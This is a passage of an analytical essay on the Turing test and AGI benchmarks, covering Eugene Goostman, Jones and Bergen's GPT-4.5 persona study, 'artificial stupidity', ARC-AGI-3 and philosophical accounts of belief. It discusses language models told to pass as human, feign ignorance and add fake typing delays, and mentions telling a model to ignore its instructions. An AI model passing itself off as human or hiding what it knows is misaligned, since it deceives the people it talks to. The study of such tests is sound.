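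Critics objected to the persona more than to the pass mark. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the complaint that posing as a foreign child was a way to hide odd replies. A hypothetical example shows how much such a persona can help a machine. Suppose a judge who is undecided about whether a contestant is human asks what a mortgage is and gets a muddled answer. Suppose also that machines of this type give a muddled answer half the time.

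- If 5% of native-speaking adults would do the same, the judge should now be 91% sure that the candidate is a machine.
- If the candidate might be a 13-year-old writing in a second language, and 40% of such children would do the same, the judge should be only 56% sure.

Goostman's one false claim, that it is a child, makes dozens of its later failures less informative. A judge doesn't have to accept the claim, and might suspect that the candidate was made young and foreign to excuse its mistakes. Most judges apparently did suspect this, or recognized Goostman as a machine some other way.

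The Reading team was open that the contest measured deception. New Atlas (2014) quotes Kevin Warwick, who spoke for the organisers, presenting the result as a wake-up call about cybercrime because computers could now trick people into trusting them.

### GPT-4.5 and the laconic teenager

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a much more careful experiment. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

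The four programs tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. ELIZA was included as a check, because if the interrogators could not tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to identify GPT-4.5 as a machine would mean very little.

Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who plays video games, has no great knowledge of the world and doesn't pretend to. The models were to use some slang, leave off full stops and usually reply in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen picked this persona because it had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

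| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 tried to pass as human in both conditions, so that lie cannot explain the difference between 36% and 73%. The persona explains it, but the experiment cannot show which part mattered, because the persona combined short replies, slang, missing full stops and professed ignorance. Jones and Bergen also did not give the persona to GPT-4o or ELIZA in this experiment, so the results do not show how much it would help a weaker program.

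Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error or a "human" turn of phrase. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Ignorance was one of the more reliable reasons for judging a candidate to be human. People who chose a candidate because it didn't know something, or had made an error, tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that a modern language model has to feign ignorance of things that most people don't know. Cynthia Clay lost votes in 1991 because a judge underestimated how much a person can know about Shakespeare. By 2025 it was largely true that machines know more than people, and a machine that answered everything it could would reveal that it was a machine.

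Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks can explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. ELIZA's tricks won only 23% of games, which supports their point. But if the machine had been truly indistinguishable from a person, interrogators could only have guessed, and it would have won about 50% of games. The machine won 73%, so interrogators were responding to some real difference between the two and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that no machine should be able to beat 50% if the test is working. It argues that the result shows only that developers can optimise an AI for a very simple version of the test, which human judges are bad at.

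### Artificial stupidity

Adding errors or delays to make a machine seem human is called "artificial stupidity". Turing's planted addition error is an early example, and the typing errors of 1991 are another. Jones and Bergen's software waited one second before replying, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character of the message it was answering, and a short random pause for "thinking". A 20-character reply to a 40-character message therefore took a little over eight seconds, although the model could have produced it much faster.

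Delays mislead the interrogator without stating anything false. They can also make a contest fairer, because they prevent judges from identifying the machine by its typing speed before reading its answers. The later Loebner contests had rules on typing speed for this reason. But a model that answers "I don't know" when it could easily give the fact is making a false statement about itself.

PARRY, Weintraub's program and Goostman played characters that excused the programs' lack of ability, while GPT-4.5 played one that concealed how much it knew. A vague "no idea" could therefore come from a program that understood nothing or from one that knew the answer. This counts against the suggestion that human-like failings are themselves a mark of intelligence, since both kinds of program have won votes with them.

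### French's seagulls

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that a skilled judge would see through all such disguises. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepts that anything that passed a thorough Turing test would be intelligent, but denies that a machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do.

His argument relies on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could exploit this:

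1. The day before the game, she measures how quickly a sample of people recognise many such words.
2. During the game, she gives the same task to both candidates.
3. She picks as the human whichever candidate's times are closer to the sample's average.

She could also ask for ratings of made-up names. French's examples include "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, which sounds awful, and "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, which sounds rather sweet. People react to these names through half-noticed associations with words like "ugly" and "cuddly", and French thought that nobody could program in all the associations that matter. Even a small physical difference would show in the answers. A person with eyes on her knees would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors, so the questions could expose her even though she was no less intelligent.

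French says the judge could not agree to avoid such questions, because any broad test of intelligence will involve categories and analogies, which draw on the same associations. He compares the Turing test to a rule on an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's philosophers certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters fail the test, as do bats.

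Many of French's questions have no correct answer for a machine to know. If the interrogator asks how funny a joke is, an honest machine gives its own rating, if it has one, and loses because its sense of humour is not human. To win, it has to report a reaction it did not have. French's ideal judge would catch crude deception like PARRY's, but a machine would then have to deceive more thoroughly to pass.

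In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions by using statistics about words. Language models also learn from statistical patterns in text, on a far larger scale, so French's claim that only a human life could supply the associations seems weaker than it did in 1990. But his prediction has not been refuted. GPT-4.5 succeeded with interrogators who made five minutes of small talk, which is little evidence of how it would do against a judge who followed French's method and had polled people the day before.

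If French is right, a machine passes an ordinary contest only because its judges are not skilled enough, and one that fails a very thorough test may still be as intelligent as anyone. French concluded that people studying intelligence in general should look at abilities such as learning new concepts, generalising and making analogies.

### Weak judges and short sessions

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that the idea behind these contests is sound but they were badly run. Much of the evidence supports this reply. RANDOM-PARRY passed because the psychiatrists judged it from interviews that other people had conducted. Computer experts could easily tell the programs of 1991 from the humans, but the organisers did not use them as judges. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the most successful interrogators said something bizarre to see the reaction, or tried standard tricks for derailing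 a language model, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Few interrogators thought to do either. Undergraduates also did somewhat better than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and places to eat.

Other evidence suggests that better judges are hard to find. In Jones and Bergen's two groups, people who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently more accurate. Longer discussions were also not significantly easier to judge in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to tell real group discussions from ones generated by a language model and succeeded 61% of the time. But these people could only read the discussions, like the judges of PARRY's transcripts, and extra time probably helps more when judges can ask questions.

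A later experiment in Finland reached much the same result as Jones and Bergen, although its authors had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This met the standard for a pass that the researchers had registered in advance, but the sample was small. Its score for the judges is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of games:

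(17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

A value of zero means that the judges did no better than chance. With only 36 games, the margin of error reaches about 0.35 at the upper end, which would mean that judges who made up their minds were right about two-thirds of the time. Failing to find a difference in so few games is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

The reply therefore helps explain why nonsense and evasion have worked, but it explains less about why knowledge counts against a candidate. A better judge would have known that some people are experts on Shakespeare, and would not have marked Clay down. But the same judge would be suspicious of a candidate who was equally expert on Shakespeare, tax law and Finnish grammar. A capable machine facing such a judge has even more reason to hide what it knows, and has to choose its mistakes more carefully.

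### Which rules make falsehood pay

Some of the rewards for falsehood came from rules that organisers could easily change. They could choose the character themselves, instead of letting programmers pick one that excuses failure, and have judges also question a real person who fits the same description. Judges would then have compared Goostman's English with a real Ukrainian schoolboy's. Matching the person to the character is not enough, since PARRY was compared with real paranoid patients and RANDOM-PARRY still passed. The character must also be one that judges expect to give sensible answers. Judges should be free to repeat questions, type gibberish and return to earlier topics, because a program that has understood nothing will struggle to stay consistent.

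Organisers could also reduce the penalty for knowledge by giving the human candidates calculators, reference books and plenty of time. A correct sum or an obscure fact would then no longer suggest that a candidate was the machine. Some penalty would remain, because a machine might still explain the fact better than most people could.

A larger change would be to ask the judges a different question. Colby came to think he learned very little by asking judges which candidate was the machine, and he preferred to have them rate particular qualities. On a scale from 0 to 9 for understanding language, one version of PARRY scored 5.25, a later version 5.48 and real patients 7.42. A misunderstanding lowers this score even if the character provides an excuse for it, and a programmer can raise the score only by making the program understand more.

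In 19% of Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogator asked whether the candidate was human. A machine that answers this truthfully loses, however good the judge is, as long as the score depends on passing for a person. It could tell the truth without losing only if the judges knew from the start that it was a machine and scored something else, such as whether its answers were right.

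## Is AGI still measured by likeness to humans?

Researchers have designed many tests in which everyone knows the candidate is a machine, and some have argued for abandoning the imitation game. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wrote that passing the Turing test was no longer a sensible goal and that pursuing it was harming the field. If they are right, premise 1, which ties AGI to how closely a machine's thinking resembles human thinking, depends on an outdated standard.

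### The case against imitation

Part of their complaint is that the test is a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the interrogator fails to find a difference, and psychology students learn early not to rely on that kind of result, because a cleverer interrogator might have found one. The test also gives no credit for partial progress, since a player who slips up in 10% of what he says will almost always lose. If two people played each other, the interrogator would have to call one of them the machine, so half of all human players would fail.

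The judges' idea of what is human also keeps changing. ELIZA struck some people as quite human when it first appeared, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges immediately recognized a program as a machine if it resembled ELIZA at all.

Hayes and Ford also disliked what a machine would have to think about to win the imitation game. It would have to plan each remark for the impression it made, hide any talent that people lack, and make the interrogator suspect the human opponent. They called such a machine an "artificial con artist" and saw little use for one. There are already plenty of people, and many programs are valuable because they are unlike people. A dog would never win the game, but dogs can think to some extent, and Hayes and Ford thought a car with a dog's abilities might be rather useful.

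Hayes and Ford compared AI with artificial flight. For centuries, inventors copied birds, giving their machines feathers, flapping wings and sometimes a beak. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at the time, because nobody knew which features kept a bird in the air, and the beak might have been needed for stability. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds. The Wright brothers treated lift, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems, and solved them with equipment that didn't resemble a bird, such as box kites and launch catapults. Engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and only later recognised it in a gull's wing. Planes still can't land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, so they would fail a Turing test for flight that required them to pass as birds.

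One defence of the Turing test is that humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, as birds once were of flight. That is a good reason to accept a perfect copy of a person as intelligent, but not to reject everything else. Robert French, who had made a similar point using seagulls, later sided with Hayes and Ford, arguing in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

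The comparison with flight is imperfect because general intelligence has no sign as obvious as a plane being in the air. Anyone could see whether the Wrights' plane was flying without comparing it to a bird. Researchers who stop using imitation as the test of general intelligence usually still rely on people in some way.

### Template and yardstick

Tests of AGI can use people as a template, giving a machine credit for doing what a person would do. They can also use people as a yardstick, in which case the task has its own scoring rule and human results are used to judge how hard it is or to set the score a machine should reach.

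A correct answer that hardly any person would give counts against a machine if the test measures how closely it resembles people, but helps it, or at least does no harm, if the test uses people only as a standard for measuring ability. The effect of a confident falsehood also varies from one test to another.

### Three tests that kept the questions

In the 1990s Chris McKinstry proposed the minimum intelligent signal test, in which the machine may answer only yes or no. He collected about 80,000 questions, such as "Is Earth a planet?" and "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" A machine that guessed would get 20 out of 20 only about once in a million attempts, so a long run of correct answers would be good evidence of some understanding.

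McKinstry intended the test to measure "humanness", but for questions like these the human answer is also the true one. The two differ only when most people are wrong. For example, many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. If the answer key follows popular opinion, the test measures likeness to humans, and if it follows the facts, the test measures accuracy. Either way, a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, so the test doesn't reward a machine for admitting ignorance. A machine that can answer 12 of 20 yes/no questions correctly can expect to score 16 if it guesses the other eight, but only 12 if it leaves them blank.

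The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that the Turing test covered too little of what people can do. A machine that only exchanges text could not tell a pen-pal the colour of a flower enclosed with a letter. To pass his Total Turing Test, a robot has to match people in the physical world as well as in conversation. Harnad dismissed talk of percentages in Turing tests as numerology, because he wanted a machine whose abilities were indistinguishable from a person's. He compared this to designing a plane that can fly, but the comparison doesn't help him much, since anyone can tell a plane from a bird. He could reply that he means what people are able to do, not how they do it. A robot that was much better than people at arithmetic might then pass, and people would serve more as a standard of ability than as something to match exactly.

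Harnad's robot fails if it says that a red flower is yellow, because a person could see the colour, but it is not penalised for repeating a common myth about flowers, because people do that too.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a test that a machine could not pass by evasion, such as joking, making spelling mistakes or changing the subject. In his Winograd Schema Challenge, the machine reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must identify what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". A machine that always picks the first noun will be right only half the time.

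Human readers settle the answers, because what "it" means depends on how people use the language. This doesn't reward human error, since competent readers can't all be wrong about what the sentence means. The machine's score is its share of correct answers, so, as in McKinstry's test, a wrong guess lowers it no more than a blank does. Human scores show how well an ordinary reader does. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right, so the challenge no longer separates them clearly from people.

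### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence in 2007 that leaves people out. It applies to any agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set.

- An *environment* μ is any game or world that a computer program could simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
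- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, averaged over chance events. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Complicated environments need longer programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so doing well in simple environments matters most, but an agent needs to do well in many environments to get a high score.

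Two invented games show how the formula treats truth. In each of ten rounds, the agent sees a coin and says "heads" or "tails". In game A, a true report earns 0.1 and a false one earns nothing. Game B reverses these rewards. Suppose the shortest program for A has 10 bits and the shortest for B has 11, because B needs an extra instruction to swap the rewards. The games' weights are then 1/1024 and 1/2048.

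| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Added to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| Always states a falsehood | 0 | 1 | 0.00049 |
| Tells the truth until it earns nothing, then switches | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00142 |

The truthful agent beats the liar only because game A has a shorter program than game B. If game B had the shorter program, the liar would win. In games of this kind, one short instruction turns a game that rewards truth into one that rewards falsehood, and the same instruction turns it back, so neither kind can outweigh the other by more than a fixed factor.

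The third agent gets the best score by telling the truth in the game that rewards it and lying in game B. To lie reliably, it still has to know how the coin landed. Accurate beliefs therefore help it in both games, while true statements help in only one. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent has good reason to find out the truth but no general reason to tell it.

The definition doesn't model intelligence on humans or measure it against them, so it doesn't support premise 1. It is also of little use as a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment and the scores depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Researchers can only estimate an agent's score from a sample of simple environments.

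### Learning new games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Chollet objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can produce skill with enough training data, whether or not the system can reason about anything else. If a program needed a million games to learn what a child learns in twenty, and both started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the child more intelligent, even if the program ended up as the stronger player.

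Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported their models' ARC-AGI scores in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, set its human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine's score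 depends on how many actions it takes compared with this baseline, as well as on whether it finishes, because a machine that tries every possible move has learned less from each one.

This baseline is a little stricter than "the average person", because people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

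GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

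The Standard score is better for comparing one company's model with another's. It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which is an argument for the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He was referring to its efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These secondary figures may be less reliable than the two main scores, because *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. ARC Prize had expected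 efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but said that Astra's results had changed this.

Astra did not play like a person. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In Turing's game, either these notes or its efficiency would have immediately revealed it as a machine. It lost no points for either in ARC-AGI-3, so the people who took part in the trials clearly served as a standard for measuring performance rather than a model to imitate.

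TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize had confirmed the result. The article doesn't name the harness, so the score may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. It also includes users' complaints that the model interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops.

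ARC Prize said in September that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games covers only some of those skills.

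ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test truthfulness either. If Astra misunderstands a rule, it wastes moves and loses points, but its score depends only on its moves. If it played perfectly and then told its user that it had lost, the false report wouldn't change its score.

### Levels and jobs

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale that rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and higher levels require it to beat 90%, 99% and finally all skilled adults. Morris and colleagues chose to judge what a system can do, not whether it thinks as people do, but they still defined the levels by comparison with human performance.

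The 2023 paper rated language models "competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only "emerging" across the full range. Aguilera Briones says that the scale places leading models at "emerging AGI", while Krakauer says that it places them at "competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. The levels don't come with a fixed set of tests, so how much a false answer lowers a model's rating depends on which tasks an examiner chooses and how she marks them.

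OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine can meet this definition without resembling the workers it outperforms. ARC scores provide little evidence of whether a system does so. OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, and EconoTimes (2026), in an article on the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, concluded that the question remained open. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a successor test, GDPval v2, but a gain over an older model doesn't show that the new one outperforms people.

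How much a falsehood matters depends on the job. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces the main score for the whole assignment to zero. Another benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, tests whether a model can find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts. Requiring five correct answers greatly reduces the credit for lucky guesses, since a guess with an even chance of being right succeeds five times in a row only once in 32.

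Falsehoods matter less in other jobs. A negotiator may do well by bluffing about the highest price she will pay. OpenAI's definition is based on the value of the work, so falsehoods count against a machine only where they make its work less valuable.

### What the successors measure

| Test or definition | What earns a good score | Role of people | Cost of a confident falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
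| Turing test | Passing for a person | Template | None if a person might say it |
| McKinstry's yes/no test | Matching the answer key | Template or none, depending on the key | One point, the same as silence |
| Total Turing Test | Matching everything people can do | Mainly template | None if a person might say it |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Correct answers | Yardstick, and source of the word meanings | One point, the same as silence |
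| Universal intelligence | Reward across many environments | None | Any reward it loses |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Completing games in few actions | Yardstick | None, since only moves count |
| Levels of AGI | Performance across many tasks | Yardstick | Depends on the tasks |
| OpenAI's definition | Economically valuable work | Yardstick | Depends on the job |

The same machine can count as AGI by one of these measures and not by another. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions considered, the claim held only under those based on performance. It failed under Chollet's approach and that of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a theory of human mental abilities. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence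 that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the individual results may be out of date because the systems have improved since. The differences between measures will probably last longer, because a machine can improve on one without improving on the others.

Krakauer objects that none of this is quite what psychologists mean by general intelligence, which is the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. He looked for the same pattern in 19 language models with results on five benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people, partly because new models tend to beat old ones at everything. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns how a model's abilities go together, and two models could show it equally strongly while making entirely different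 mistakes.

AGI is still measured partly by likeness to humans, through the choice of tasks. ARC Prize's definition covers the skills a human can acquire, and Hendrycks and colleagues list human mental abilities. A machine that could find its way by echoes as well as a bat would get no credit for that skill under either. This makes the tests human-centred, as Hayes and Ford complained, but they don't require a machine to copy human errors.

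Premise 1 would therefore be closer to current practice if it read: "Whether a machine is AGI depends on whether it does at least as well as people at what people can do." Part of step 3 would still hold. If skilled adults answer 80% of some questions correctly, a machine can meet the standard while getting a fifth of them wrong, and its mistakes needn't be the same as theirs. Step 4 would no longer hold, because a machine that gets 99% right does better than one that gets 80%.

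The new premise still doesn't make truthfulness a criterion. Most of these tests reward correct answers or successful actions, and a machine can often do well on them without being truthful. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it may even outscore a machine that admits its ignorance. The legal benchmark is an exception because its designers decided that one invented citation should outweigh everything else in the assignment. Designers of other tests could do the same, but they would need a reason other than likeness to humans, since human lawyers have invented citations too.

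## Must a thinker be right about most things?

Some philosophers hold that a creature can have beliefs only if most of them are true. If they are right, a machine that was wrong about nearly everything would not be thinking. This reason for demanding truth does not depend on how closely the machine resembles a human.

The best-known argument for this view comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he holds that nobody can believe something without knowing that the belief might be false, so he does not claim that thinkers are infallible. Someone could train a mouse with the right vocal cords to say "cheese", but the mouse would mean nothing by it.

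### Interpreting a stranger

In another essay, *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no translator. She can observe which sentences he accepts as true and what is happening when he accepts them. But whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, and she knows neither.

Suppose he says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit". It might also mean "fox", if he wrongly believes that rabbits are foxes. Any translation will fit the evidence if the interpreter can invent a false belief to go with it, so she has to limit the false beliefs:

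1. She assumes that he mostly follows basic logic, and uses this to identify his words for "not", "and" and "all".
2. She finds sentences that he accepts only in certain circumstances, such as when a rabbit is in view, and takes those circumstances to be what makes the sentences true.
3. She uses the words in those sentences to interpret his other sentences, and prefers readings that make them true.
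4. She accepts that he is wrong where this makes better sense of him overall, for example if he mistook a hare for a rabbit in poor light.

Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson later admitted that the name was misleading, because it suggests kindness, when the interpreter has no other way to understand the speaker.

Jackman traces the principle to N. L. Wilson, who took a name to refer to whatever would make the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Suppose someone says that "Canberra" is Australia's capital, lies inland, was a planned city and has a famous opera house on the harbour. Three of these statements are true of Canberra and only one is true of Sydney, so by Wilson's rule she means Canberra and is wrong about the opera house.

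If interpretation works like this, nobody can understand a speaker and also find him mostly wrong. One objection is that the interpreter and the speaker might share false beliefs. Davidson replies by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes the speaker to accept each sentence. Using the same method, she would also find him mostly right by her own standards, which are correct.

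This reply works only if an all-knowing interpreter would have to use the same method. If she could discover his beliefs another way, she might find most of them false. Davidson thinks there is no other way, because in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this claim about causes as the crucial part of Davidson's theory.

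*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that Davidson's account of interpretation does not support his conclusions about the mind. There might be minds that no interpreter could understand, just as there may be objects that an ordinary telescope cannot detect because they neither give off nor reflect light. Davidson denies that there could be such minds, because he thinks a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to a speaker's beliefs. Someone who rejects this strong claim can accept everything he says about interpreters without concluding that thinkers must be mostly right.

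### One wrong bird, or no birds at all

The difference between a mistake and a failure to mean anything is easier to see with three people talking about "birds" in a park.

Anna says that birds have feathers and lay eggs, and she correctly points out sparrows and ducks. Then she calls a crow a blackbird. She has a false belief about that bird, but everything else she says shows that she is talking about birds.

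Ben says that birds have four legs, bark and chase sticks, and he says "bird" when a spaniel runs past. All of this is false of birds but true, or nearly true, of dogs, so it is sensible to conclude that he uses the word "bird" to mean dog.

Suppose Carl says "bird" when he sees a spaniel, a bench or an empty path, with no pattern. He also says that birds are prime numbers and that they happened last Tuesday. No translation of his words makes much of this true, so we have no reason to think he means birds, or anything else, by "bird".

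People can still be wrong about a great deal. Someone in the ancient world might have thought that the stars were small lamps fixed to a dome a few miles up. Her theory was false, but she was still talking about stars, because she used the word when they came out and was right about which were brightest and where they rose. Davidson gives special weight to simple cases like these. So a thinker has to be right about a great many things, but most of them are dull.

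### What typed conversation leaves out

In *Turing's Test*, Davidson asks whether an interrogator could interpret a machine by exchanging typed messages with it. He drops the human competitor from Turing's original game, so the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. He makes this change because the contest puts too much emphasis on tricks, and because a machine might think even if it were easy to tell from a person. He notes that an interrogator in the original game might take even a pebble wired to the terminal for an unusually truculent woman, so the pebble would get some score.

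Suppose the object replies in good English and seems to know about the world. Davidson accepts that thought must have gone into these replies, but the thought might have been the programmer's. The programmer knew what the words meant and may have given the object only rules for combining them. If the screen shows "A dog is an animal", the interrogator can't tell whether the object connects the word "dog" with dogs.

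People normally find this out in one of two ways. They see that a speaker is human and assume she learned her words in the usual way, or they watch how she responds to things they can see too. A typed conversation rules out both, so Davidson wants the interrogator to be able to see the object and watch it deal with the world.

Davidson thinks even this would not be enough, because meaning also depends on history. He imagines a person who learned the word "dog" from cogs, animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this person sees a real dog and says "dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog. On this view, a computer that had never encountered a dog could not mean dog by "dog", even if its sensors and program made it say "That's a dog" at the right times.

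*Representation and Interpretation*, a related essay in the same collection, adds that nothing can have just one belief. A computer may store the fact that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. But it doesn't know this unless it also knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson saw no reason in principle why a computer could not acquire all this knowledge and think.

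Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on turing*, calls the argument about causes fallacious. He accepts that causal links between a thinker and an object matter in some cases, but denies that Davidson has given any reason to think Turing was wrong. The demand for the right history also leads to a conclusion that many people will find harder to believe than the theory itself. Davidson imagines lightning striking a log in a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and answer questions in English, but Davidson concludes that it would have no thoughts.

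Davidson's point about watching a machine is more convincing than his point about its history. Nobody could interpret one of GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes, such as "extend8 to3", from the text alone, but an observer who saw the ARC-AGI-3 game and the move that followed could probably work it out. The observer would be using Davidson's method, which would work only if most of the notes fitted what was happening in the game.

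### Beliefs that an agent ought to have

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view based on predicting behaviour, whether or not the agent can speak. He called his method the intentional stance:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do whatever should satisfy those desires if those beliefs are true.

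A driver approaching a red light ought to believe that it is red and want to avoid a crash, so she will probably brake. With this method, we assume her beliefs are true because that lets us make a definite prediction. We couldn't predict what she would do by assuming only that she has some false belief about the light, because there are many ways to be wrong about it.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. That may include a chess program, since a good way to predict its next move is to work out the best one. Davidson disagrees, because he thinks a computer cannot literally play chess unless it wants to win, which requires other desires and a general idea of what games and rules are. This disagreement matters less for AGI than it might seem, because a machine that can do only one thing is not generally intelligent on anyone's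 definition.

### Truth or similarity?

Stephen Stich, a critic of Dennett, objected that people are often irrational and that others still understand them perfectly well. In his example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a 25-cent coin and gives 11 cents in change. An ideally rational agent would give 13 cents, so Dennett's method cannot be used to work out what the boy believes. An ordinary customer has no trouble understanding him, because she knows how people get subtraction wrong and may have made the same mistake.

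Stich concluded that people interpret others by comparing them with themselves. This explains why some errors are easier to understand than others, and why a true statement can fail to express a belief. Stich described an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Her statement was true, but she had lost the surrounding beliefs that would have made it express a belief about McKinley.

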